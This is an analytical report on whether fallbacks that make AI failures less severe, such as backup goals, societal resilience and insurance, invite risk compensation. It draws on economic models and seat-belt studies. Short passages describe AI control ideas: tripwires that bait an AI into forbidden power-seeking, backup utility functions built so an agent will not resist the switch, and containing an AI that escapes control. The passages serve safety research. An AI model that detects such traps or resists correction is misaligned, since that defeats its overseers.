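# Risk compensation and moral hazard from measures that make AI failures less severe

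## What fallbacks for AI failure are, and who might respond to them

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when one is better protected. In the standard example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out the safety improvements of the time by driving more dangerously. Measures that would make an AI failure less severe, but not less likely, could have a similar effect. A company, a government or the public may come to count on such a measure and take risks it would otherwise have avoided, or neglect other precautions, which would undo some of the measure's benefit.

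*Prevention* lowers the probability of a failure, while a *fallback* makes a failure less severe if it happens anyway. Someone frying food can stay by the stove, which is prevention because it makes a fire less likely. Their landlord can install a ceiling sprinkler, which is a fallback because it keeps a fire from destroying the flat if one starts anyway. The expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by its severity, so halving either one halves the expected loss, provided the other doesn't change.

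With AI, prevention includes testing a system before release and *alignment*, which means getting a system to reliably pursue what people want from it. A fallback might be a cautious secondary goal that takes over when the main one proves faulty. It might also be a plan to keep delivering food and medicine while engineers shut down the networks that a runaway system depends on, or an insurance policy that pays the people the system harmed.

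### The case for making failures less bad

One of the clearer arguments for working on fallbacks comes from people who worry more about suffering than extinction. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, was concerned with what researchers now call s-risks. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define these as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far.

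Gloor starts from the point that "AI escapes human control" covers many different outcomes. An uncontrolled AI might build worker machines whose internal processes can suffer, run simulations of evolution detailed enough to contain sentient minds, or fight other AI systems over resources. How much of this happens would depend on the AI's goal. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would use nearly all available matter for paperclips, leaving little for anything else. A system whose goal is only to protect one paperclip could spend almost all its resources on defence, research and expansion, which is where Gloor expects the suffering to occur. Losing control to the second system could therefore be much worse than losing control to the first.

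He also thinks avoiding the worst outcomes is easier than reaching the best one. A flourishing future requires that the right group build the AI, work out which values it should have, find a way to program them in, and perhaps get decision theory right. Someone who only wants to rule out the worst outcomes can fail at several of these. This is plausible, but it rests on reasoning rather than empirical evidence. Tobias Baumann shares the hope in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, but he concedes that the hard part may be getting any reliable guarantee about an advanced AI at all. In that case, avoiding the worst outcomes would be nearly as hard as reaching the best one.

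Gloor proposes what he calls "fail-safe" measures, a broader term than "fallback". They include research on control and shut-down mechanisms for whichever type of AI would fail worst, which is prevention aimed at the worst failures. Fallbacks correspond to what he calls "graceful fails", safety nets that make the outcome as good as possible once control is lost. One of his examples is a "dummy goal" for early experiments. It would be easy to program and interesting enough for researchers to track their progress with, and it would lead to a decent outcome if the system unexpectedly jumped to superhuman intelligence.

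Gloor's paper does not discuss whether such measures could weaken prevention. His only caveat about side effects is that the work must not speed up AI development, and he describes the measures as positive, or at worst "unobjectionable", from the standpoint of virtually every other value system. That is fair if the measures don't change how anyone else behaves. But a laboratory that trusted its dummy goal might run an experiment it would otherwise have put off, and someone who cares mainly about extinction would then have good reason to object.

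Sotala and Gloor do foresee one behavioural response, from other machines. If an AI's fallback goal were to reduce suffering, rival superintelligences would have an incentive to create suffering to coerce it. Baumann expects no strong trade-off between worst-case measures and alignment, because people will design artificial agents from scratch and can build in both. This engineering point leaves open whether people who have one will keep working as hard on the other.

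### Technical, societal and financial fallbacks

Technical fallbacks change what a failed system does. Baumann's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* collects a number of them, including these:

- **Tripwires.** Designers plant a tempting opportunity to do something forbidden, such as gaining power by extortion. If the AI takes the bait, it triggers its own shutdown. A superintelligent system might well recognise the trap.
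- **Backup utility functions.** A utility function is a numerical statement of what an agent wants. If the primary one fails, the agent switches to a more cautious one. Writing both as conditions inside a single function might remove the agent's incentive to resist the switch.
- **Benign test environments.** Developers give a system under test a simple goal, chosen so that if it escapes, it at least does not produce suffering on a vast scale.

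Baumann warns that many or all of his suggestions may prove infeasible. In the comments under his introduction, the 2016 paper's author is harsher. He now considers most of his own ideas inapplicable and too "clumsy", dislikes many of Baumann's for similar reasons, and would rather see research on bargaining and threats between AI systems. *Project Ideas* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explores choosing training data and methods so that an AI that escapes control at least has no spiteful preferences, meaning no desire to frustrate others for its own sake. The article rates such schemes as significantly worse than successful alignment. A fallback that still leaves humanity out of power gives developers little reason to become complacent.

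Societal fallbacks limit the harm a failure does to everyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes societal resilience as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Its examples include response protocols for AI-assisted cyberattacks and screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Whether a measure is a fallback or prevention depends on the failure in question. Screening is a fallback if the failure is a chatbot explaining how to make a pathogen, but prevention if the failure is somebody making one.

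The most drastic plans are for loss of control, when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) has responders first contain the system by cutting off what it needs to keep operating (data centres, networks, robots, factories, electricity). They then eliminate the threat before lifting the containment, since otherwise the incident would start again, and finally repair the damage. His measures range from monitoring and isolation to shutting down critical infrastructure, with authorities accepting catastrophic collateral damage to avoid something worse. He therefore also wants robust food supplies, medicine supplies and power systems, so that these measures do less harm. He expects such preparations to deter a hostile AI too, by making it less sure that a takeover would succeed.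 If he is right, some fallbacks make failures less likely as well as less severe.

Financial fallbacks change who pays for physical damage but don't reduce it, so they make a failure less severe only for the party that would otherwise have paid. Insurance does this by contract, a legal cap on liability does it by statute, and a government rescue does it after the event, often without any promise beforehand. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI developers may have this protection without buying it. A firm whose assets are smaller than the harm it could do is "judgment-proof", since bankruptcy caps its losses. The prospect of a bailout caps them in the same way, which Trout calls "charity hazard". Policy can also increase what developers stand to lose. Grande (2026), in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants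 Liable For Rogue Hacks*, reports that several US senators called on 30 September for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, arguing that this would give companies more incentive to prevent harm.

### Three responses and a way to measure them

People often use "risk compensation" and "moral hazard" interchangeably, but they differ. In risk compensation, people take more risk because they are better protected, though they may still bear any loss that remains. An example is a cook who leaves the stove to answer the phone because there is a sprinkler overhead. In moral hazard, people take more risk, or less care, because someone else will bear part of the loss, as when the cook leaves the stove because the landlord's insurer will pay for a fire. *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, a paper on automated systems by NASA engineers Morris, Maddalon and Miner, describes moral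 hazard as a party feeling more comfortable with undue risks because another party will carry the costs.

The difference affects how concerned we should be. A cook who bears the whole loss and gives up some safety to take a phone call has made a trade, possibly a sensible one. When the loss is an *externality*, meaning that it falls on people other than the one who chose the risk, nobody has weighed it properly. A family in the flat upstairs, for example, shares the risk but gets no benefit from the call.

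*Crowding out* is spending less on prevention because a fallback exists, or because others are already providing safety. A landlord who installs a sprinkler and then stops paying for stove inspections has crowded out prevention, even if the cook is as careful as before.

All three responses eat into the benefit of a measure, and one number captures how far. The *offset rate* is the share of the predicted benefit that changed behaviour takes away:

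offset rate = 1 − (actual reduction ÷ reduction predicted if behaviour stayed the same)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a flat has a 1% chance of a serious fire each year and such a fire costs £200,000. The expected loss is £2,000 a year. A sprinkler cuts the cost of a fire to £50,000, so if nobody changes their habits, the expected loss falls by £1,500 to £500 a year. If people do change their habits, the reduction may be different.

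| Chance of fire after the sprinkler | Expected yearly loss | Actual reduction | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | £500 | £1,500 | 0 |
| 2% | £1,000 | £1,000 | 0.33 |
| 4% | £2,000 | £0 | 1 |
| 5% | £2,500 | −£500 | 1.33 |

Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* distinguishes these possibilities. More dangerous use can undo a safety improvement partly, fully or more than fully. The measure backfires when the offset rate is above 1. In this example, the chance of fire would have to more than quadruple for that to happen, because the sprinkler cuts the loss from a fire to a quarter. In the 2% row, the expected loss is half what it was, even though fires have doubled. Anyone who counted only fires would wrongly conclude that the sprinkler had failed.

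People planning for AI disasters can easily stop after predicting how much a fallback would reduce the harm. The chapter on recovery in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats prevention and resilience as complementary for a *fixed* assessment of the catastrophe. This is a reasonable way to separate the two in a calculation, but it assumes an offset rate of zero, meaning that riskier behavior cancels none of the predicted reduction.

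### Who could respond

Developers have the most direct control over the probability of failure. They decide how much to test and what *capability level* to deploy, meaning how powerful the system is and how widely it is used. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, describe how a fallback might change these decisions for AI agents that carry out tasks like booking and paying. Before an agent acts, it can estimate whether the action matches what the user wanted, and stop to ask if the estimate falls below some threshold. Users find constant questions tiresome, so if the software can easily undo mistakes by releasing held money and retrying a failed application, developers may be tempted to lower the threshold and let the agent guess. Yet some losses, such as a forfeited deposit, cannot be undone. Bhatia and Neuman present this as a hypothesis and say they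 have not measured it in working systems. They would keep the recovery mechanisms anyway and record every rollback against the reputation of the agent that caused it.

A developer's competitors can respond even if the developer does not. In the model behind *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a safety breakthrough can lead companies to adopt riskier systems to beat their rivals, which can erase the whole benefit. This does not happen when companies already perform at a level that would be prohibitively expensive to exceed, because they cannot trade the extra safety for more performance.

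Governments and funders affect the probability of AI failures through regulation and research money. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), governments already do some prevention, by encouraging or requiring safety frameworks from leading developers, and some preparation for failures, by mandating reports of serious incidents and updating their response plans. Gruetzemacher recommends resilience partly because it is politically tractable and pausing AI development is not. He is probably right, but this also makes it conceivable that resilience work will crowd out prevention. A minister who can announce a resilience programme this year may feel less pressure to fight for limits on developers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls incident response and resilience necessary particularly where prevention is difficult,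 and a government could read that as a reason to add fallbacks or as an excuse to give up on prevention.

Fallbacks could also make governments more willing to take safety measures. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a necessary emergency shutdown if they expect its harm to be manageable. If so, the fallback's actual benefit could exceed its predicted benefit, which would make the offset rate negative.

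The public affects the probability of AI failure indirectly, as voters who want regulation or lose interest in it and as users who decide how much to entrust to AI. Their response, like everyone's, depends on what they *believe* about a fallback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested, so people could become less careful because they trust protection that turns out not to work.

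A fallback gives a party reason to relax only if the party was already worried about the loss. Baumann doubts that there will ever be economic incentives to guard against s-risks. A company that never considered s-risks has no precautions against them to drop, however good the fallback. Gloor expects safety nets to be easiest to introduce among researchers who already know the risks, and these researchers are the ones who could become less careful. A cap on liability works differently because the company gets the full benefit, while the people it might harm are no safer. In each case, the response depends on whether the reduction in severity matters to the party that controls the probability of failure.

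## How a smaller loss changes the amount of prevention worth buying

The landlord who cuts back on stove inspections after installing a sprinkler may be acting reasonably, because preventing a fire is worth less when the fire would do less damage. How much of the sprinkler's benefit is lost depends on how quickly the chance of a fire rises as inspections decrease.

### Self-protection and self-insurance

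Ehrlich and Becker (1972) give the standard economic account in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*. Besides purchased insurance, they distinguish *self-protection*, their term for prevention, from *self-insurance*, a fallback that people arrange for themselves. In *The Problem of the Uninsured*, Ehrlich and Yin (2012) apply the distinction to health, counting diet and exercise as self-protection and early detection of a serious illness as self-insurance. They note that some measures do both.

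The blog Healthcare Economist sets out the 1972 model of self-protection. A person has income I, may lose L, and can spend an amount e on making the loss less likely. The probability of the loss, p(e), falls as e rises. U stands for utility, meaning how much good a given sum does the person. The person chooses e to make average utility as high as possible:

[1 − p(e)] × U(I − e) + p(e) × U(I − L − e)

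The first half covers the case where nothing goes wrong, and the second half the case where the loss happens anyway. Spending on prevention appears in both because the person pays for it either way. The best amount to spend is the amount at which an extra pound would gain as much as it costs. The gain is the fall in the probability of the loss multiplied by the difference in utility between the good outcome and the bad one. A fallback brings the bad outcome closer to the good one, so each pound spent on prevention gains less.

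This is why the two tend to be substitutes. Ehrlich and Yin state as a proposition that, for a given amount of bought insurance, a person who has more of one will want less of the other. They prove that better prevention reduces the demand for fallbacks, because when a loss is less likely there is less reason to spend money on shrinking it. It is a little less certain that better fallbacks reduce the demand for prevention. Someone who would have almost nothing left after a loss may refuse to spend even a small sum on prevention, because they would miss that money badly if the loss happened anyway. With a fallback they would miss it less, so in extreme cases they could buy more prevention.

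### When protection encourages prevention

Market insurance and prevention can be complements, meaning that people with more of one want more of the other. Ehrlich and Becker found that insurance has two opposing effects on prevention. It narrows the gap between the good outcome and the bad one, which discourages prevention. But if the insurer charges careful customers less, each precaution also lowers the premium, which encourages prevention. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, calls the possibility that the two are complements surprising.

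Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, describes a person who has 200 and faces a 65% chance of losing 100. The person can pay 30 to cut that chance to 35%. Paying changes neither average wealth, which is 135, nor its variance. But it lowers the worst outcome from 100 to 70, because the 30 is spent even if the loss still happens. Someone who particularly dislikes very bad outcomes will decline. Peter reports that for the same reason there is no general rule that more risk-averse people buy more prevention.

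If the price of prevention falls from 30 to 29, buying prevention raises average wealth from 135 to 136, but a cautious enough person still declines. Suppose this person can buy full insurance at a premium equal to their expected loss, from an insurer who checks their precautions. They then end up with 135 for certain without prevention and 136 for certain with it, so they buy the prevention. The insurance removes the outcome they feared, in which they pay for prevention and still suffer the loss.

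All this depends on the insurer seeing what the customer does. Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, separately analyses care that the insurer observes and care that it does not. When the insurer does not observe care, the premium cannot reward precautions, and Ehrlich and Becker expected insurance usually to discourage them. Ehrlich and Yin think insurers are unlikely to monitor customers under typical health policies, which charge everyone in a large pool the same premium. They also point out that most American emergency rooms must treat urgent cases whether or not the patient can pay, which in effect gives the patient self-insurance at zero cost.

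Many fallbacks for AI failures would be more like the emergency room than the monitored policy. A national food reserve protects a developer's staff and customers equally well no matter how carefully the developer tested its system. Unless somebody makes access or price depend on precautions, such fallbacks only discourage prevention, because they lack Ehrlich and Becker's second effect, the reward for taking precautions.

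### How much prevention an actor gives up

To find the size of the response, it helps to drop risk aversion and suppose that a pound is worth the same to the actor in good times and bad. The actor then simply chooses e to make the expected loss plus the cost of prevention as small as possible:

p(e) × L + e

What follows is a fresh derivation for this special case, with invented figures, and not a result from Ehrlich and Becker's paper.

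One more unit of effort costs 1, so it is worth buying as long as it takes more than 1 off the expected loss. At the best level it takes off exactly 1. Now let h be the share of the remaining probability that one more unit removes, so that h = 0.1 means a tenth of whatever risk is left. In symbols, h(e) = −p′(e) ÷ p(e), where p′ is the rate at which the probability changes with effort. Removing a tenth of the probability also removes a tenth of the expected loss. At the actor's best level of effort, then, h × expected loss = 1, or

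expected loss = 1 ÷ h(e)

L no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the size of the loss affects the expected loss only through the effort the actor chooses. If each unit of effort lowers the probability by less than the one before, a smaller loss leads to less effort, or at least no more. Whether the expected loss rises or falls therefore depends on whether h is higher or lower at the reduced level of effort.

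If early units of effort remove a larger share of the remaining risk than later ones, h rises as effort falls, and the expected loss goes down. If every unit removes the same share, the expected loss doesn't change. If later units remove a larger share, h falls as effort falls, and the fallback raises the expected loss. These cases correspond to the shape of ln p, the logarithm of the probability, because h is the steepness of its downward slope. The expected loss falls if ln p is convex in effort (the slope flattens as effort increases), is unchanged if ln p is linear, and rises if ln p is concave (the slope gets steeper).

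Ordinary diminishing returns, where each unit of effort removes fewer percentage points of risk than the last, are compatible with all three possibilities. Peter mentions convexity of ln p as one of the conditions that guarantee a single best level of effort in the standard model. A theorist who assumes this convexity to simplify the mathematics also assumes, in the simple case above, that a fallback never backfires.

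### Three worked cases

The table applies the formula to three kinds of prevention. An arrow leads from the value before the fallback to the value after it.

| Probability of failure | Loss L | Effort e | Probability p | Expected loss | Expected loss if effort had not changed | Loss plus effort | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/(1+e) | 100 → 25 | 9 → 4 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 10 → 5 | 2.5 | 19 → 9 | 1/3 |
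| p = exp(−0.1e) | 100 → 25 | 23.0 → 9.2 | 0.1 → 0.4 | 10 → 10 | 2.5 | 33.0 → 19.2 | 1 |
| p = (1−e)², e from 0 to 1 | 5 → 2.5 | 0.9 → 0.8 | 0.01 → 0.04 | 0.05 → 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.95 → 0.90 | 3 |

With p = 1/(1+e), the first unit of effort halves the risk, while the tenth removes only about 9% of what is left. An actor who cuts back therefore gives up the least effective precautions first. Failures become twice as likely but a quarter as bad, so the expected loss falls from 10 to 5. It would have fallen to 2.5 if the actor had kept up the old effort. The cutback thus cancels 2.5 of the predicted 7.5 reduction, an offset rate of one third. A stronger fallback loses a smaller share of its benefit. If it cut the loss from a failure to 1, the actor would stop all prevention and failure would be certain. The expected loss would then be 1 instead of the predicted 0.1, but the offset rate would be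 only about 9%.

In the exponential case, p = exp(−ae), prevention works like a row of identical filters, each of which catches the same share of whatever gets past the one before. Here h always equals a, so the expected loss is always 1/a, or 10 when a is 0.1. If a fallback cuts the loss to a quarter, the actor removes filters until failures are four times as likely. This fully offsets the smaller loss, so the whole benefit of the fallback is money saved on prevention.

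The change still matters to anyone who is risk-averse, because a 10% chance of losing 100 has become a 40% chance of losing 25, which has the same average loss but a much smaller worst case. Similarly, Ehrlich and Yin argue that when spending on prevention and spending on self-insurance lower the expected loss equally, self-insurance reduces the variance more, so risk-averse people benefit more from it.

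The complete offset also depends on two conditions. The loss must be at least 10, because below that the actor has no prevention left to give up, and any further cut in the loss reduces the expected loss in full. Effort must also be able to bring the risk as close to zero as anyone likes. In an earlier version of their model, Ehrlich and Yin used an exponential with a floor, which is a part of the risk that no amount of spending removes. Suppose the floor is a probability of 0.05 and a is still 0.1. The same cut in the loss, from 100 to 25, now takes the expected loss from 15 to 11.25, and the offset rate is two thirds. The fallback keeps its full value on the part of the risk below the floor, because care never affected that part and taking less care can't increase it. This is a fairly strong argument for fallbacks against AI failures that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

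In the last row, a fault causes harm only if two independent checks both miss it, and each check misses a share 1 − e of faults. When effort falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the share of faults each check misses rises from 10% to 20%, and the share both miss rises from 1% to 4%. Cutting effort by a ninth therefore makes failure four times as likely, because the last precautions removed the largest share of the remaining risk. The fallback only halves the loss from each failure, so the expected loss doubles.

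Any prevention that can reduce the probability to zero at a finite cost has this shape, at least as the probability approaches zero. AI developers cannot buy anything close to that certainty today, so this case seems less likely for them than the first. It could still arise where protection is almost useless until it is nearly complete, as with a sealed test environment that a system can leave through any hole the engineers have not closed.

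The actor's total cost falls in all three rows, and it would fall however the probability of failure depends on effort. The actor could always keep the old level of effort and face a smaller loss, so it will change its effort only if that lowers the total further. In the backfiring case, the actor saves 0.1 on effort and accepts an extra 0.05 in expected loss. An actor who bears the whole loss has no reason to regret this, and an outsider who objected would be objecting to someone spending less on safety and more on other things.

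Precautions are often all-or-nothing, so a smaller loss can cause a sudden change in behaviour. *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* (1988) warns that effort need not change smoothly, or even always in the same direction, as the terms of an insurance policy change. Suppose a single safety measure costs 5 and cuts the chance of failure from 20% to 10%. It is worth buying as long as the loss is above 50. If a fallback reduces the loss from 100 to 60, the actor keeps the measure and the expected loss falls from 10 to 6. If a better fallback reduces the loss to 40, the actor drops the measure and the expected loss is 8. Someone who tested only the weaker fallback would find an offset rate of zero and might wrongly expect the same from the stronger one.

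### When part of the loss falls on other people

The reassuring result about total cost assumes that the actor bears the whole loss. AI developers would not. Split the loss into the actor's own part and everyone else's, and suppose the actor is purely self-interested. The actor then minimises

p(e) × own loss + e

This expression does not include other people's loss, so that loss does not affect effort. The next table again uses the first kind of prevention, p = 1/(1+e), and starts from a failure that causes a total loss of 100, of which the actor bears a quarter. These figures, like the three cases above, are this report's own calculations.

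| Situation | Own loss | Others' loss | Effort | Probability | Total expected loss | Total expected loss plus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 25 | 75 | 4 | 0.20 | 20 | 24 |
| Fallback for others only | 25 | 25 | 4 | 0.20 | 10 | 14 |
| Rescue that shifts the loss | 9 | 91 | 2 | 0.33 | 33.3 | 35.3 |
| Fallback for the actor only | 9 | 75 | 2 | 0.33 | 28 | 30 |

Prevention is too low even without a fallback. The actor chooses an effort of 4, but would choose 9 if it faced the full 100. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) find a similar shortfall among insured people whose neighbours' carelessness can spread to them. Each person's precautions also protect the others, who do not pay for them, so everyone does too little. In their model, insurers can partly correct this by limiting cover through deductibles, which leave the first part of any loss with the customer.

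A fallback that reduces only other people's loss leaves the actor's effort at 4, so the offset rate is zero and the public gets the full predicted benefit. Emergency food supplies would be close to this case for a company that never expected to pay for a famine. A company that cares about strangers would count part of their loss as its own and might relax a little, but the same concern would also have made it more careful to begin with.

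A rescue shifts 16 of the actor's loss of 25 to taxpayers or creditors, but the failure still costs 100 in total. The actor's effort falls to 2, the probability of failure rises from a fifth to a third, and the total expected loss rises from 20 to 33.3. The offset rate does not apply here because the rescue would not have reduced severity even if behaviour had stayed the same. Bank rescues raise this problem, although they can also stop a failure from spreading, in which case they reduce severity as well as shifting losses. A fallback that the actor trusts but that fails when needed has the same effect. If the actor wrongly believes its own loss has fallen to 9, its effort falls to 2 while a failure still costs 100.

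Discussion of rescues tends to miss the case in the bottom row, where the fallback removes 16 of damage and shifts nothing onto anyone. For example, an AI company might harden its own servers against a system that escapes from them. The company then takes less care because it is safer, but others would lose as much in a failure as before. The expected loss rises from 20 to 28 instead of falling to the predicted 16.8, an offset rate of 3.5. The same kind of prevention gave an offset rate of one third when the actor bore the whole loss. Who the fallback protects can therefore matter more than the shape of the prevention curve.

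Liability changes the result by making the actor pay for other people's losses. If the company in the table had to pay for all the harm, it would choose an effort of 9, and the total expected loss would be 10. A fallback that cut others' losses from 75 to 25 would then also reduce what the company owed for a failure, so it would put in less effort. The expected loss would fall to about 7.1 instead of the predicted 5, an offset rate of 0.41. Without liability, the same fallback had an offset rate of zero but left an expected loss of 10. A low offset rate can therefore be a bad sign, because it may mean that the actor was never taking much care to protect others.

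Insurance can partly undo the incentives to take care that liability creates. Shavell (1982), in *On Liability and Insurance*, compares insurers who have information about their customers' behaviour with those who do not, and concludes that insurance markets alter these incentives. In the table's terms, a liability policy that pays 75 of the 100, at a premium that ignores precautions, puts the company back at an effort of 4.

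A smaller loss can also affect both how carefully people do something and whether they do it at all. Shavell (2005) draws this distinction in *Liability for Accidents*, such as between how fast someone drives and whether they drive. A developer might keep its testing budget the same and deploy a more powerful system, which is the response Trammell's model describes.

### The break-even rule

A simpler calculation works without knowing anything about the prevention curve. If a fallback cuts severity by a fraction r, the loss that remains is 1 − r of what it was. The expected loss is back where it started when the probability has risen by a factor of

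1 ÷ (1 − r)

A fallback that halves severity breaks even if failures become twice as likely. One that removes 90% of the harm can tolerate ten times as many failures, and one that removes 99% can tolerate a hundred times as many. The rule also gives the offset rate for smaller responses. If the probability rises by a factor k, a line of algebra from the definition yields

offset rate = (k − 1) × (1 − r) ÷ r

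A modest change in behaviour can cancel the benefit of a fallback only if the fallback is weak. If failures double, a fallback that removes half the harm of each failure loses all its benefit, one that removes three quarters loses a third, and one that removes 90% loses a ninth.

The probability of a failure also cannot exceed 1, which limits how far it can rise. If a fallback removes 90% of the harm, the expected loss increases only if the failure becomes more than ten times as likely, which is impossible if its probability was already above 10%. The probability of a rarer failure can rise by a larger factor. A failure with a 0.1% chance could become a thousand times as likely, so even a fallback that removes 99% of the harm could in principle leave the expected loss ten times higher.

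## People protected from their own accidents: cars, racing and overdose reversal

The break-even rule gives the change in behaviour that would cancel a fallback's benefit. Researchers have tried for fifty years to measure how much behaviour actually changes, and they have argued about cars the longest.

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring several safety features in new cars. The economist David Henderson, on Econlib, lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, padded instrument panels and dual braking systems. All of these except the brakes protect the people in the car when it crashes.

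### Peltzman's claim and the reanalyses

Engineering studies implied that the US would have had about 20% more road deaths each year without these features. Peltzman objected that the engineers had assumed people would drive as before. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), he fitted a statistical model to death rates from before the rules, projected deaths without the rules, and found no difference between the projection and the deaths that occurred. He wrote that his most confident result was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

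Robertson (1977), one of Peltzman's critics, explains the reasoning behind this in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*. On this account, drivers have a "demand for risk" because more intense driving saves time, which they can spend earning money, but it also makes a crash more likely. If a crash will do the driver less harm, more intense driving becomes worthwhile. Pedestrians and motorcyclists then suffer the extra crashes without the protection of, for example, a padded dashboard. Peltzman's figures fitted this account when he compared years, with fewer deaths inside cars and more outside them, but not when he compared states.

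Even if Peltzman's figures were right, they would not show that drivers cancelled the whole benefit, because he gave another reason that the rules achieved so little: some buyers would have chosen safer cars anyway. In a short book from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, he made the weaker claim that the evidence was broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking. Henderson, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the results, recalls that Peltzman was testing whether the rules had met their goal, not whether their benefits exceeded their costs. Henderson thinks that getting somewhere faster should count as a benefit. That is reasonable for the driver, but pedestrians don't share the benefit.

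The projection was the weak point, because many things affect road deaths from year to year and a model that fits the past can be badly wrong a few years later. In an exchange with Peltzman, *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), Joksch built a "model" of pedestrian deaths only to show how easy trend models are to misuse.

In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, Robertson (1981) avoided the problem by comparing vehicles instead of years. He used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, controlling for vehicle type and age. Cars that met the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. Robertson estimated that the standards saved about 37,000 lives over the four years. However,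 better brakes could have saved enough pedestrians to hide some increase in reckless driving.

Economists who revisited Peltzman's question also found much smaller effects. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting in data over time, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on a richer data set and found little or no offsetting. Drivers may respond as Peltzman argued, but probably by less than he estimated.

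### Risk homeostasis

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman and proposed, in his theory of *risk homeostasis* (1982), that people have a fixed target level of risk and adjust their driving to stay at it, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. If he is right, the offset rate is 1 for every safety measure that doesn't change how much risk people want.

The previous section's exponential case also produced an offset rate of 1, but only because of one particular relationship between effort and risk. Wilde's drivers would give up the whole benefit whatever that relationship was. Henderson compares offsetting behaviour to the law of demand. When something gets cheaper, people buy more, but not necessarily so much more that they spend more in total.

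Most researchers reject the strong form of Wilde's theory because some safety measures have lastingly reduced deaths, as the seat-belt evidence below shows. Defenders can reply that people took the missing risk elsewhere, perhaps by driving more miles. But no result could count against the theory unless they specify in advance where the extra risk will appear. It is also hard to see how drivers could keep to a target level of risk, because the chance of dying on any one trip is so small that they would not notice if it halved.

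### Seat-belt laws

US states began requiring people to wear seat belts at different times, starting with New York in December 1984, so researchers could compare states that had just passed a law with states that had not. They could also separate the belt's direct effect from its effect on driving by looking at deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. A belt protects only the person wearing it, so these deaths should rise if belts make people drive worse.

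The early studies disagreed. According to Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Evans and Graham (1991) compared states and found that the laws significantly increased deaths among people outside cars. But Evans and Graham had no data on belt use. Some researchers who had such data found that higher belt use either made no significant difference to deaths or was associated with more of them, both inside and outside cars. Cohen and Einav think this is because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which can make belt use look like a cause of deaths.

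Their own study, published in 2003, covered all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They first estimated how much each law increased belt use, and then used only that increase to estimate the effect on deaths. Primary laws, which let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, increased belt use by about 22 percentage points. Secondary laws, which let police fine only drivers they had already stopped for something else, increased it by about 11 points.

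A 1% rise in belt use reduced deaths inside cars by about 0.13% and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. Cohen and Einav reproduced the earlier finding of more deaths outside cars only when they ignored lasting differences between states. They also found no significant effect for pedestrians alone or in accident counts from 17 states.

This is good evidence against a complete offset, but weaker evidence against a partial one. Cohen and Einav's best estimate is that a 1% rise in belt use reduces deaths outside cars by 0.04%, but the statistical uncertainty ranges from a fall of about 0.28% to a rise of about 0.2%. If the true figure were a 0.2% rise, and the risk of a crash went up equally for everyone, a rough calculation from their results would give an offset rate of about two thirds. At their best estimate, the offset rate would be negative, because drivers would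 have become slightly more careful.

The benefit was also smaller than the government had predicted. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, which is 46% to 73% fewer than the 5,536 the government expected. This gap is not the offset rate, because a prediction can be too high for reasons unrelated to careless driving. For example, observers counted belts in daylight, usually in midweek, and people who buckled up then may not have done so late on a Saturday night.

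Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis of the laws, extended it to 2019, and added newer statistical methods that allow a law's effect to differ between states and change over time. Primary laws were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths inside cars, and most estimates again showed no effect on people outside. But when they gave more weight to populous states, a switch from a secondary to a primary law was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions of the analysis. Drivers may therefore have compensated somewhat, but not enough to undo the benefit.

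They also found that deaths inside cars were about 5% lower in the year a primary law took effect and more than 8% lower after four or more years. The benefit should have shrunk if drivers had gradually begun taking more risks because they were better protected.

### Brakes, racing and helmets

Anti-lock brakes help drivers avoid crashes by letting them keep steering during an emergency stop. This makes them a form of prevention, but drivers can respond to them in the same way as to a fallback. In the 1980s, Aschenbrenner and Biehl studied a Munich taxi company that ran otherwise similar cabs with and without these brakes. The two groups had about the same accident rate. Observers who rode along without knowing which cabs had anti-lock brakes recorded sharper turns and poorer lane-keeping in the cabs that had them. Henderson also mentions later studies in which drivers with these brakes followed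 the car in front more closely.

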